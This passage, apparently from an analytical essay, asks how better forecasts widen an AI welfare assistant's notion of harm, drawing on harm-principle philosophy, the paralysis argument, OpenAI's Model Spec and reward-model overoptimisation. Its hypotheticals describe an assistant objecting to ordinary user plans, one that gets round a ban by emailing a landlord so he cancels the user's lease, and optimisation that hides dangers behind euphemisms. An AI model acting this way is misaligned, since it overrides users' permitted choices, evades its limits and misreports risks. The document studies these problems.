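An ultrasound scan also finds something that already exists, whereas an assistant that objects to a restaurant is predicting an event that may never happen. The assistant's errors could be larger than the scan's and harder to notice. Ahn and colleagues could compare diagnoses with deaths because South Korea recorded both, but when a guardrail blocks an action, nobody sees what the action would have led to. Zhao and colleagues got around this for computer tasks by running proposed actions in an isolated copy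 of the system and observing the results. Developers can't use this method to test how an action would affect the next fifteen years of someone's life.

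## Whether a wider scope of harm is a mistake

The South Korean scans found real tumours, but most of the operations that followed were probably unnecessary. An assistant could likewise correctly predict what a plan will lead to and still be wrong to object to it. Lawyers and moral philosophers have long argued, mostly about criminal law and personal ethics, over what follows from discovering that an act does harm. A developer who has to set a threshold faces the same disagreements.

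### Harms that existed before anyone knew about them

For much of the twentieth century, parents painted nurseries with lead paint and smoked in the car with their children. Most parents thought both habits were harmless, but the lead damaged some of these children's brains and the smoke damaged their lungs. When people learned of the damage, they began to call the habits harmful without changing the meaning of "harm", which had always covered such damage.

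A defender of the upgraded assistant can argue in the same way:

1. Whether an act harms someone depends on what it does to her, whatever anyone knows about it.
2. Some acts do harm that nobody has discovered yet.
3. A harm standard is supposed to pick out the acts that do harm.
4. Therefore, when better forecasts reveal such a harm and the assistant starts to count it, the assistant is applying the same standard more accurately.

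One objection to the first premise is that an assistant usually discovers only a raised probability of harm, and a risk that comes to nothing may harm nobody. But the researchers who studied lead were in the same position. They knew that it damaged some children but often could not say which ones, and this was reason enough to stop using lead paint. The second premise is hard to deny, although some of what is discovered, like most of the Korean tumours, turns out to be harmless.

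Lead paint is an easy case, because the damage was severe, the children hadn't chosen it and other paints would have worked. A small, distant harm is a harder case. Suppose a user wants to join a choir, and the assistant correctly foresees that standing through rehearsals will give her three days of mild back pain in fifteen years. We would call the same pain a harm, though a trivial one, if it were coming next week, and it will hurt just as much later, so a standard that scored it at zero would be wrong.

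The argument therefore shows that the pain counts as harm, but not that the assistant should object. If the pain scores 0.001 and the threshold is 0.1, the assistant will help her join. Even if a hundred such discoveries brought the total up to the threshold, whether she should stay at home would still depend on how much she likes singing.

### Mill's principle when most conduct harms someone

In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce a person only to prevent harm to others, not for his own good. Under this rule, an assistant could not protect the user's heart by stopping her from opening a restaurant. It would have to show that the restaurant would harm someone else, so the rule protects her only if that is hard to show.

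Harcourt (1999), in *The Collapse of the Harm Principle*, argues that it has become easy to claim harm. In the 1960s, liberals such as the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used Mill's harm principle against conservatives who wanted the law to enforce sexual morality. By the 1990s, conservatives were arguing from harm too. When 14 Chicago neighbourhoods voted in November 1998 to close their bars and liquor stores, the mayor said people were voting for home values and children, not for prohibition. New York's mayor defended a crackdown on begging and graffiti by saying that disorder leads to robbery and murder. Campaigners for legal drugs, who used to call marijuana use a victimless crime, now spoke of the harm done by the war on drugs.

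Mill and Hart held that harm to others was a necessary condition for restricting what someone does. If people can make a serious case that almost any conduct harms someone, the condition rules out almost no restrictions. They then have to argue about which harms are worse, and Mill's principle gives them no way to compare harms.

Harcourt considers a reply that resembles the discovery argument, that the liberals of the 1960s may have been wrong about the facts. On this view, drinking and pornography do cause harm, so the law may regulate them, while the harm principle still protects things like lies that defraud nobody. Others might reply that much of the new evidence is poor and that courts should examine it more strictly. Harcourt had himself challenged a study that linked disorder to crime. But he thinks both replies overlook that the principle had stayed narrow because its defenders relied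 on other values to decide which harms mattered. Mill cared about people's development, Hart about human suffering, and Joel Feinberg, who wrote the standard modern treatment, about respect for persons.

The restaurant shows how such a value works. If it takes half the customers of the café next door, the café's owner is worse off. Feinberg counts a setback as harm only if it also wrongs the person, and fair competition doesn't wrong anyone, so on his account the new restaurant does the owner no harm. A more accurate forecast of the café's losses wouldn't change that. But these extra values don't always favour freedom. Mill thought a state could legitimately forbid couples to marry unless they could show they had the means to support a family.

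A welfare floor can fail in the way Harcourt describes. Suppose a developer defines the floor as leaving people free unless their plans would cause harm. Once the assistant can find some harm in every plan, the user has no freedom left above the floor. A floor at a fixed level of wellbeing, combined with a threshold, is more robust because the choir still passes. But forecasts can't establish that the floor should be 40 or the threshold 0.1. When nearly every plan carries some harm, those two numbers largely determine how free the user is, and the developer needs reasons for them that go beyond harm, such as the value of running one's own life.

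Smith (2004), in *The Hollowness of the Harm Principle*, proposes dropping the principle from public debate. Harcourt is more hopeful and thinks the principle's collapse may make people notice that restrictions also do harm, and look for remedies narrower than a ban. A welfare assistant that took this approach would score the harm done by its own objections, including the heart disease it would cause by keeping some people in their offices.

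### Harm that passes through later choices

The legal theorist Andreas von Hirsch argued in 1996 that criminal law needs a separate account of "remote" harms, which depend on some further contingency. Duff and Marshall (2015), in *‘Abstract Endangerment’, Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, describe his three kinds:

- Harm may depend on someone else's choice, as when a man leaves a gun in his car and a thief steals it and shoots somebody.
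- It may build up only if many people do the same thing, such as throwing rubbish into a river.
- It may follow from most acts of a certain type but not from all of them. A driver over the alcohol limit may know from tests that she still drives safely.

In the first kind, the harm cannot simply be blamed on the man who left the gun. Von Hirsch developed this point with Andrew Simester in a book that Ferzan (2013) reviews in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point*. They hold that a probability of later harm is not enough to make an act criminal, because people are "distinctively responsible for the consequences of their own actions". The first person must do more than act in a way that others may copy. He must be involved in the later wrong, for instance by urging it, advising on it or supplying a product whose core function is to do harm, such as a military flamethrower.

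This condition would exclude many of the harms that a stronger forecaster finds. Suppose a user wants to lend her brother $2,000 for rent, and the assistant sees a 10 percent chance that he will gamble it away. On Simester and von Hirsch's view, the gambling is his responsibility because she is not involved in it, and that would still be true if the chance were 60 percent.

Ferzan finds this too narrow. She sees no ground for excusing somebody who knows that her act may help another person do harm and has no good reason to act. She quotes the legal philosopher Michael Moore, who says that nobody has a moral privilege to send a jogger across Central Park at night for cigarettes. The test, in her view, is whether the risk is justified, and the answer can change with the forecast. The rent is a good reason to lend the money at 10 percent, but at 60 percent the user should probably pay the landlord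 directly. On this view, people's responsibilities grow with what they can foresee, and an assistant that takes account of more remote harms is not making a mistake.

Ferzan's view seems better for an assistant that gives advice. If the assistant kept quiet about the 60 percent because the gambling would be the brother's fault, it would help neither of them. Von Hirsch's concern has more force when somebody faces blame or punishment, which is what he was writing about.

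Sometimes the harm depends on what the user herself later chooses. Simester and von Hirsch object to banning harmless conduct on the ground that it may tempt someone to do harm later. They argue that this treats the person like a child who can't control herself. They mean harm to others, but the objection also applies to the restaurant. Whether stress ruins the user's sleep depends partly on whether she hires a manager or closes on Mondays. The assistant predicts these decisions as it would the weather, although she hasn't made them yet and could decide differently after a warning.

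Better forecasts can also narrow the scope of remote harm. Ferzan asks why the racing driver Mario Andretti must obey a limit of 55 miles an hour. Duff and Marshall answer that the state may have good reason to ban a type of conduct to prevent harm, even if some instances are harmless. The state could exempt drivers who pass a special test, but someone would have to pay for the tests, and a general exception for safe drivers would encourage overconfident drivers to speed. An assistant that can predict how a particular person drives has less need for a blanket rule.

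### The paralysis argument

MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, which a journal published in 2021, apply remote harm to everything a person does. Their argument has four premises:

1. Almost any action has many effects on other people in the future that nobody can foresee.
2. These will include serious harms and serious benefits, and the agent has no more reason to expect one than the other.
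3. Reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing it, and also stronger than reasons to benefit people.
4. The unforeseeable effects matter more in total than the foreseeable ones.

It seems to follow that people should do as little as possible, so that they merely allow whatever harm occurs. MacAskill and Mogensen find this absurd. They present it as a problem for the third premise, which combines two principles that many opponents of consequentialism accept. (Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences.)

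They support the first premise with the example of driving to the supermarket to buy milk. The drive slightly delays other drivers, some of whom will conceive a child that day. A difference of milliseconds can determine which sperm fertilises the egg, so the delay can lead to the birth of a different child, who grows up and affects other people. An average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and three in every thousand accidents are fatal. Over the generations, the drive will therefore cause some deaths and prevent others.

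MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a pair of magic dice in a box to show why the deaths prevented don't make up for the deaths caused. If you shake the box, you gain a dollar, and the roll either saves a life or kills someone, depending on whether it falls below the average. Most people who accept the third premise would say you should leave the box alone. MacAskill and Mogensen think driving to the supermarket is much the same.

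Richens and colleagues' harm-penalised utility gives a similar result if the default action is to do nothing and the AI calculates harm separately for each person. Suppose an action makes each of 1,000 strangers equally likely to gain or lose one unit of wellbeing. The expected gains and losses cancel, but the expected harm is 500. Even with a mild aversion to harm of λ = 0.1, the AI will act only if the action's other foreseeable benefits exceed 50 units. With a million strangers, the threshold is 50,000.

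The problem can arise within a single life. Suppose that leaving home five minutes late one morning slightly changes the timing of every later journey a user makes. On the figures above, she has about a 1 percent chance of being in a fatal accident at some point (3.5 × 0.003), whenever she leaves, but the delay changes which accident that would be. If the accidents with and without the delay are independent, leaving late has roughly a 1 percent chance of putting her in a fatal accident she would otherwise have avoided, and the same chance of sparing her one. If such an accident counts as a harm of 20, as heart disease did, the expected harm is about 0.2, twice the assistant's threshold. The assistant therefore objects to the delay, even though it doesn't change her risk. It would also object to her leaving five minutes early if she usually left at the later time.

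One could reply that nobody can complain about an action that leaves everyone's prospects at least as good as before. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an ambulance whose onboard AI will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a greater number of people on board. They think a town would be wrong to use such an ambulance, even though it might make everyone there safer on average. The ambulance case is a weaker answer for the user who leaves late, because nobody is sacrificing her for other people. The assistant could subtract the accidents a choice prevents from those it causes, as long as both would happen to her.

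But subtracting would make the drug in Richens and colleagues' example, which some patients are fatally allergic to, count as harmless because it saves more people than it kills. Their formula was meant to prevent this result.

Another reply, close to von Hirsch's, is that people don't do harm when it comes about through someone else's voluntary acts. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who could sell weapons to a brutal dictator. The trader should refuse even though the dictator will then buy them elsewhere, and they think the best explanation is that by selling, the trader would do harm through the dictator. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, favours a narrower notion of cause. We might blame the arms trader, but we don't blame every supply chain that made a murder possible. The trader also knows what the weapons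 are for, while the shopper can't point to any death that her trip makes more likely. The example shows that people can do harm through others' choices, but not that unforeseeable harm should count against an action.

Doing nothing may also count as doing harm. In an example MacAskill and Mogensen take from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, an earthquake throws you on top of someone who will suffocate unless you move. Lying still would be closer to killing her than to letting her die. They admit that because of cases like this, they are not fully confident that their argument recommends keeping still. An AI might be in a similar position if a hospital had replaced nurses' medication checks with it, since patients could die because it stayed silent.

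If the argument works, it also applies to the assistant's own interventions, because objecting to a lease changes the future as much as signing one. An assistant that accepted the argument would find harm in all of the user's plans, but it would have no more justification for stopping them than for helping with them.

MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to act for the sake of the distant future, for example by working to prevent an engineered pandemic. The expected long-term benefits can then outweigh the long-term harms. But this permits only actions with that aim, so nearly everything a person did would have to serve future generations. An assistant that adopted this solution would have to judge the restaurant by its benefit to future generations.

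### Whether ignorance had been holding the conclusion off

James Lenman's *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) uses our ignorance of the distant future to argue against consequentialism. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009), he argues that the foreseeable effects of many acts are a tiny part of their total effects. If the right act is the one with the best actual consequences, we can hardly tell whether Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust. Since we obviously can tell, Lenman concludes that consequentialism must be false. The notes reply that a life we know we can save is no less valuable because other lives may also be at stake.

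Lenman thinks that people should ordinarily disregard effects they can't foresee, which would stop the paralysis argument at the start. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that anyone can draw the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects. If the line were a fixed probability, a person could ignore a risk just below it, whether of killing one person or a million.

Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, offers another way to set distant effects aside. She distinguishes between which act will turn out better and which has the higher expected value. She agrees that we are clueless about the first, because distant effects don't fade and don't reliably cancel out. If 10,000 strangers each gain or lose one unit at random, the total will typically be about 80 units above or below zero, which would far outweigh the benefit of helping an old lady across the road.

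Expected value is different, because we have no more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to some distant disaster than that not helping her will. If we give the two possibilities equal probability, they cancel out and only the foreseeable effects remain. Lenman objects that this relies on the principle of indifference, which tells us to give options equal probability when our evidence doesn't favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory answers. For example, a book of unknown colour has a one in two chance of being red if the options are "red" and "not red", but a much lower chance if each colour is a separate option. Greaves thinks the principle is still safe to use in simple cases like the old lady's.

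Ignorance therefore keeps an assistant from paralysis if it weighs harms and benefits equally, but not if it gives harm extra weight, because equal chances of gain and loss for 10,000 strangers still come to an expected harm of 5,000. An assistant that gives harm extra weight can avoid paralysis only by leaving the strangers out, as the weak assistant left out heart disease. The table shows how improving forecasts affect plans that bring the user one unit of benefit.

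| What the assistant knows about the 10,000 strangers | Weighs harm and benefit equally | Gives harm extra weight (λ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and leaves them out | Helps | Helps |
| Each is equally likely to gain or lose | Helps | Objects |
| Exactly who gains and who loses | Objects to about half of plans | Objects to almost every plan |

Perfect forecasts hardly help the harm-averse assistant, because nearly every plan harms between 4,800 and 5,200 of the strangers. The other assistant also learns about the benefits from them, and half of its plans turn out to be better than they looked. But it now objects to half of what the user wants to do, when before it objected to nothing. Its objections would be correct in the sense that those plans would do more harm than good. The user might still question why effects on strangers born in 2150 should determine whether she joins a choir.

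No real assistant will know which strangers gain, since that can depend on milliseconds. An upgrade is more likely to give it partial evidence that points in different directions. For instance, the assistant may learn that running a business brings stress, which is bad for the heart, but also more control over one's work, which may be good for it. Greaves calls this complex cluelessness and thinks it is a real problem, because the principle of indifference doesn't apply when there are reasons on both sides. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she believes.

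If Greaves is right, a moderate improvement in forecasting could leave an assistant worse placed to judge harm. An assistant that can forecast only a week ahead could reasonably treat the effects on the user's heart in fifteen years as equally likely to be good or bad. Once it can forecast further, it has reasons to expect both good and bad effects, but no agreed way to weigh them. If it then reports a foreseen harm of 0.2, the figure depends on a guess about the weights, and the user has good reason to ask what the guess was.

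## Listing the harms in advance

If people can't agree how to weigh a job's stress against the control it gives a person, a developer may prefer to list the harms in advance, as Weld and Etzioni did for their planner, rather than leave the weighing to the assistant. The list settles what counts as harm, but it may leave open how bad each harm is, what to compare it with, and how likely it must be before the assistant objects. Whether better forecasts change the list's scope depends mostly on whether its entries are acts or outcomes.

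### Acts and outcomes

An act list contains things the assistant must not do or help with, such as giving instructions for a nerve agent. To check a reply against this entry, one only has to read the reply. An outcome list contains results, such as someone's death. If L is the list, the assistant objects to an action a

- under an act list, when a is in L;
- under an outcome list, when the foreseen harm from the outcomes in L reaches the threshold.

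Only the second rule uses a forecast. Better forecasts therefore leave an act list's scope alone, while every newly discovered way of causing a death adds to the foreseen harm of some action. (Better information also clears some actions, so an outcome list doesn't always widen overall.)

A list of harmful outcomes stops an AI from objecting to new kinds of harm. In the hypothetical rerun of 1,000 plans, a list of familiar outcomes would have prevented the 12 new objections that rested on outcomes no one had rated, such as weakened friendships. A list of harmful acts would have prevented all 40 objections the new forecasts added, including any that were justified.

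Suppose the restaurant assistant's act list has three entries: forging the user's signature, moving her money without her consent, and helping her exceed the maximum dose of a medicine. A second assistant has an outcome list containing death and heart disease, and it objects to any plan with at least a 0.5 percent chance of causing either. A final upgrade lets both assistants read building inspections, from which they learn that the restaurant's boiler leaks carbon monoxide.

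| Forecast of leaving her job for the restaurant | Act list | Outcome list |
|---|---|---|
| Weak: loss of income only | Helps | Helps |
| Strong: 1% chance of causing heart disease | Helps | Objects |
| With effects in both directions: 1.5% chance | Helps | Objects |
| Adds a 30% chance that the boiler kills her | Helps | Objects |

The act list protects her freedom in the second and third rows, but in the fourth it may lead to her death. The outcome list covers the boiler even if its developer never thought about boilers. An act list can also be strict. If it included leaving a salaried job with less than a year's savings, the assistant might object to the restaurant under every forecast, even one in which she thrives.

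Some entries that look like acts are partly defined by outcomes. Judging whether an action "endangers" someone requires estimating a probability, so a ban on endangering people will widen as forecasts improve, just as a list of outcomes would. Even the nerve agent entry can shift in practice. Someone could split a request for the instructions into five harmless-looking questions, and a more capable model is more likely to detect the combined request. It would refuse more requests, although the rule would still cover the same act.

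### Deciding before or after the case arises

The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992), in *Rules versus Standards*, compares settling a law's content before people act with settling it afterwards. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour is a rule, because lawmakers have already decided how fast is too fast. A ban on driving at an excessive speed is a standard, which leaves that decision to a court. Rules usually take more work to write but less work to apply, both for the court and for drivers who want to know in advance what it will decide. Writing a rule is therefore more worthwhile when the same situation arises often.

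Suppose experts charge $30,000 to write a rule about mixing two common medicines, and judging each case individually costs $3 more than looking up the answer. The rule pays for itself after 10,000 cases. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users might get that many questions about the medicines quickly, but 10,000 users might never ask it whether to leave an orchestra to care for a parent.

Language models can judge individual cases for much less than $3 each, which weakens this argument for rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives other reasons for writing them. An assistant rarely knows a user's whole situation, and specific guidance makes its behaviour more predictable. If the only rule were "be helpful and safe", the model would decide which requests to refuse, and people would have no way to debate which ones it should. OpenAI also argues that greater intelligence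 can't settle how to trade values off against each other.

Another reason to list the harms in advance is that a welfare assistant's standard can change with every upgrade unless somebody records the earlier decisions and holds the new version to them. A court's decision that a certain speed was excessive can become a precedent for later cases, but an assistant's judgement about one user's restaurant doesn't bind the next version.

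An act list suits harms that people can recognise from the act itself and that require little weighing, such as sexual content involving children. It also suits nerve agents, because the first case could kill thousands of people before anyone judged it. An outcome list is better for grave harms with too many causes to list, such as poisoning at home, provided the assistant's forecasts are good. It combines Kaplow's two methods, since the developer chooses the outcomes in advance and the assistant works out case by case which actions lead to them. Neither kind of list works well for career changes or family quarrels, because so much depends on the person.

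### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, combines specific prohibitions with a general aim of avoiding harm. The newest version, dated October 29, 2026, is organised around five values, including minimising harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. As forecasts improve, the model will have more foreseeable consequences to consider, even if the boundaries stay the same. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

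The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the "red-line principles" unchanged between the old version and the new. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) rules out using its models to facilitate "critical and high severity harms, such as" violence, terrorism, child abuse, mass surveillance and the creation of biological or nuclear weapons. "Such as" leaves the list open, so someone has to judge whether an unlisted harm is severe enough to count. To decide whether the model would "facilitate" a harm, they also need some idea of what a person will do with its help.

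More specific rules in the 2025 version are closer to a pure list of forbidden acts. The model must not give a precise recipe for methamphetamine, with quantities, temperatures or durations, even to someone interested in its history. But the same rule covers detailed steps for activities that "could harm people or property". Read literally, that includes deep-frying, since hot oil can cause burns and fires. OpenAI describes its limits as a "currently comprehensive snapshot", so it evidently expects to change them.

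The same version lists the general aim, preventing OpenAI's models from causing "serious harm to users or others", as a company goal. In March 2026 OpenAI explained that such goals are not direct instructions to the model, though they should help settle how to apply an ambiguous rule. On that reading, a model that foresaw the user's heart disease would have no general duty to prevent it. The October 2026 revision may be a step toward giving the model itself this aim. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is exploring ways to train models in the five values themselves, and OpenAI writes in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it wants them to use good judgement where their instructions give no guidance.

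OpenAI limits this judgement. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes from the new version, it warns that a model risks "paternalism or worse" if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model may point out overlooked consequences and help a user reflect, for example before she sends an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would eventually decide as her decision. It could therefore tell the restaurant's future owner about her heart, but would have to leave the choice to her.

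Preventing imminent harm is mostly a job for people at the company. The 2025 version forbids the model from acting as "an enforcer of laws or morality", such as by reporting a user on its own initiative. OpenAI says it monitors use automatically and, after human review, may refer cases to the police if they involve "an imminent threat of serious physical harm" or another severe risk to public safety. The approach to teenagers is more protective. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, principles added in December 2025 direct the model to prioritize prevention and early intervention when it sees a credible risk to a user aged 13 to 17, and to encourage involving parents or other trusted adults.

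### Two lists of hazards

Lists also help people test AI systems. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks, released version 1.0 of its AILuminate safety benchmark in December 2024. The benchmark has 12 hazard categories, including violent crimes, indiscriminate weapons, defamation, and specialised advice on subjects such as health and money. It scores a chatbot's replies to test prompts and doesn't measure what happens to anyone afterwards, so it is closer to an act list, even though some of the category names sound like outcomes. A chatbot could score well and still give a user advice that harms her years later.

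In *In Quest of an Extensible Multi-Level Harm Taxonomy for Adversarial AI*, Khan and Prithula (2026) offer a much broader list for analysing harm in general. They say there is no agreed list of harms, and propose 66 types in 11 categories, most of which are outcomes such as "Mental Health Harm" and "Job Loss and Economic Insecurity". They report that the list covers every harm in a collection of more than 1,500 AI incidents, and they also tried it on the futures portrayed in 16 major works of science fiction.

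That coverage is useful for classifying harm after it has happened. As a standard for a welfare assistant, the list would rule out very little, because an entry like "Mental Health Harm" could cover anything from psychosis to a bad week. The restaurant could fall under both entries just quoted, and under "Health and Disease Harm" as well. But stopping the user from opening it could fall under "Loss of Individual Control, Agency, and Choice", so an assistant using this list would find a harm whether it objected or not. Khan and Prithula suggest judging severity partly by how long a harm lasts and whether anyone can reverse it. That would help distinguish a bad week from psychosis, but the assistant couldn't use it to decide how much freedom is worth a 1 percent risk of heart disease.

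### Harms that nobody listed

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in 2024 but did not add a section on protecting people's ties to the wider world until October 2025. That section discourages language that could make users isolated or emotionally reliant on the model. In the same update, the company extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. OpenAI had changed one of its models earlier that month to recognise distress better, so in this case at least some of the training came before the amended list.

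A long relationship with a chatbot is hard to put on a list of harmful acts, because each reply may be kind and harmless by itself and the harm comes from thousands of them together. Listing "social isolation" as a harmful outcome would cover the problem, but an assistant with good forecasts might then also object to a user's plan to move to a remote village or spend a year writing a novel.

### Keeping to the letter of the list

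An assistant, or the person using it, can also get around a list of harms without breaking it. OpenAI gives the example of a model that must refuse to give tips for getting away with shoplifting but should tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. A thief could learn those methods by posing as a shopkeeper. OpenAI concedes that this is "not ideal", but says it would be impractical to withhold all knowledge that someone might misuse. It treats such cases as misuse by the person, not misbehaviour by the model.

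The assistant's own workarounds are more worrying, since a welfare objective may give it a reason to seek them. If the act list forbids it to cancel the user's lease, it could email the landlord about her low savings and let him cancel it. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec bars the model from getting around prohibitions by delegation or indirect action, which would rule this out.

But to apply that rule, the assistant has to predict what the landlord will do with the email, which it wouldn't need to do if it were only banned from cancelling the lease itself. The ban on indirectly causing a cancellation will therefore cover more actions as the assistant gets better at predicting landlords. The user may welcome this, because the extra restriction falls on the assistant and not on her. But if the developer applies the same kind of rule to the user's own actions, more and more of them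 may count as indirect forms of something on the list.

### Stretching the words

The words on a list can change meaning even if nobody edits the list. Suppose the outcome list includes "injury", by which its developer meant broken bones. The assistant relies on a language model to interpret the word, and a later model, trained on more recent writing, counts lasting stress as a psychological injury. This would be concept creep. The strong forecast gave the user a 40 percent chance of lasting stress (0.8 × 0.5), which is 80 times the 0.5 percent threshold, so the restaurant now exceeds the threshold even though nobody has learned anything new about her health.

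Lists of acts have the same weakness. "Weapon" could come to include kitchen knives, and the assistant would then refuse to tell a cook how to sharpen one. In Asimov's fiction, the Machines stretched a law about harming a human being to cover humanity as a whole. An entry such as "more than 4 grams of paracetamol in a day" is much harder to stretch, but few of the harms that matter to people can be defined by a measurable amount.

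OpenAI also made a heading cover new cases when it extended its self-harm section to delusions and mania. This wasn't harm-concept drift, because the company chose and published the change. If a model had begun applying "self-harm" to these cases by itself, users might have had the same conversations, but nobody would have had a chance to object to the change.

### Amending the list

A defender of lists can reply that developers may amend them whenever they find a gap or a bad reading. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't anticipate every case and needs later rulings. It also sees an advantage in publishing rules, because any change to them must then be explicit. Amendments can narrow a list as well as extend it. Developers must decide on each amendment, so a list of acts that grows only in this way doesn't drift as long as its words keep their meaning.

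Listing harms in advance causes delays. OpenAI announced updates to the Model Spec in September, October and December 2025, but the next one in its release notes came eight months later, in August 2026. Models then have to learn the new text. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec for between zero and three months ahead, and that training may lag behind. Constantin reports that OpenAI has also acknowledged that its models do not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version.

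Suppose an unlisted harm affects 500 users a month. If the developer takes four months to notice it, two to agree on a new entry and three to train and release a new model, 4,500 people will have suffered it. That may be acceptable for the sake of a stable list if the harm is mild and people recover from it. The same delay would be unacceptable for a nerve agent, so the worst acts need to be on the list from the start.

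A developer could fill the gap by letting the assistant respond to unlisted harms until somebody amends the list. The assistant would then rely on its forecasts again, and with a threshold of 0.5 percent it would again object to the restaurant. With a much higher threshold for unlisted harms, such as a 20 percent chance of death, it would warn the user about the boiler and still help her leave her job once the boiler was repaired.

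## Freezing the definition

A developer who doesn't trust a list to cover every harm can let the assistant learn what counts as harm and then stop the learning at a set date. The resulting frozen definition can be used to score outcomes nobody listed, and later raters can't change it. But a learned standard depends on several things, and if only one is frozen, the others can still change.

### What a developer can freeze

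At least five things could stay fixed:

- **The wording.** The written instructions stay the same, but each new language model may read them differently.
- **The labelled examples.** The developer keeps the old human judgements and fits each new model to them. The models may still differ on unrated cases.
- **The trained weights.** These are the numbers inside the reward model. The developer has to keep the whole old network, including the language model inside it.
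- **The judgements of a population at a date.** The assistant counts as harmful whatever people in 2026, say, would have judged harmful. It then has to predict their verdicts on cases they never saw.
- **The forecasts.** The assistant goes on predicting what it would have predicted on the chosen date.

Suppose the developer freezes one of these while the restaurant assistant still has its weak forecasts, then upgrades the rest. The new forecasts give the plan a 40 percent chance of causing lasting stress and a 1 percent chance of causing heart disease. Suppose also that a newer language model would read "harm" to include lasting stress and put it 5 points below the welfare floor. (The numbers are again invented, and the threshold is still 0.1.)

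| What the developer freezes | Foreseen harm after the upgrade | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.2, or 2.15 if the new model counts stress | Objects |
| Labelled examples | 0.2, or 2.15 if the new model counts stress | Objects |
| Trained weights | 0.2 | Objects |
| People's judgements of outcomes | 0.2 | Objects |
| People's judgements of plans | 0 | Helps |
| Forecasts | 0 | Helps |

Freezing the weights keeps stress out of the definition of harm, but the assistant still objects, because foreseen harm rises with the probabilities even when the scores are fixed. In the invented rerun of 1,000 plans, restoring the old standard removed only 36 of the 110 extra objections, while restoring the old forecasts removed 80.

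People's judgements of plans give a different result because they include their forecasts. If people in 2026 saw no danger in opening a restaurant because they didn't know about the link between stress and heart disease, a standard that copies their verdict will miss that danger too.

An assistant with frozen forecasts would never learn about the restaurant's dangerous boiler. To avoid this, the developer could keep the old forecasts only for judging harm and use new ones for everything else. But the assistant might then book a boiler repair when the user asked for one, yet ignore the boiler's leak when deciding whether to warn her.

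For *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model on English text from 1700 to 1913 and tested it on descriptions of 2,344 historical events. Surprise rose for later events in models with historical cutoffs, but stayed fairly flat in a modern model. The 1913 model answered 43 percent of a set of easy science questions correctly, against 77 percent for a smaller modern model. Some of that gap comes from having less text to learn from, but an adviser whose training text stopped in 1913 couldn't recommend penicillin however much it had read. A clean cutoff is also hard to achieve. Luo and colleagues report that another model, whose text was supposed to end in 1930, can name the US president of 1936.

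### New cases and heavy optimisation

Freezing the weights gives the developer the most control over the standard, but the model will still have to judge forecast outcomes unlike those in its training. *RSafe* (2025) describes this problem in ShieldGemma-9B, which screens text for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material, and which failed to flag a harmful text outside those four categories. Judgments of familiar content can also be unreliable. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that rewording a pair of answers without changing their meaning can reverse which one a reward model prefers.

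A frozen standard can sometimes work on new topics. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) left four risk topics out of a classifier's training, and the classifier did about as well on three of them as a version trained on everything. But an unsafe request on a new topic may resemble other unsafe requests, while a friendship that slowly becomes less close doesn't resemble anything in such a training set.

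Errors of this kind matter more when an AI searches for whatever its standard scores well. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a large reward model standing in for human judgement. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, selected or trained a language model's answers to score well on a small one, and then scored the results with the large one. The true score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from the original model's. When the method was to generate n answers and keep the best-scoring one, the true score followed

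R(d) = d(α − βd),

and when it was reinforcement learning, the true score followed

R(d) = d(α − β log d).

Here α measures how fast the true score rises at first, and β how fast the small model's errors reduce the gain. Both depend on the small model's size and how much data it learned from. With α = 1 and β = 0.25 (invented values), the first formula peaks at d = 2, which means picking the best of about 150 answers. At d = 3, the best of about 22,000, the gain is a quarter below its peak.

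Suppose the restaurant assistant drafts many versions of a business plan and recommends the one its frozen standard scores as least harmful. It will probably find a safer plan among a few drafts, but among 22,000 it may pick one whose dangers the standard misses, or one that describes chronic stress as "an intense working rhythm". Better forecasts reveal harms, but overoptimisation tends to hide them, so an assistant could overlook real dangers in its own suggestions while objecting to more of what the user proposes.

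Later work found the same curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), which studied methods that train on human preferences without a separate reward model. The newest result concerns the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

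√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They prove this for a simplified model, and it fits experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises the ceiling set by the data by only about 22 percent. Once K passes roughly log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do damage. A developer who freezes the labels fixes M, but later assistants will probably be able to search much harder.

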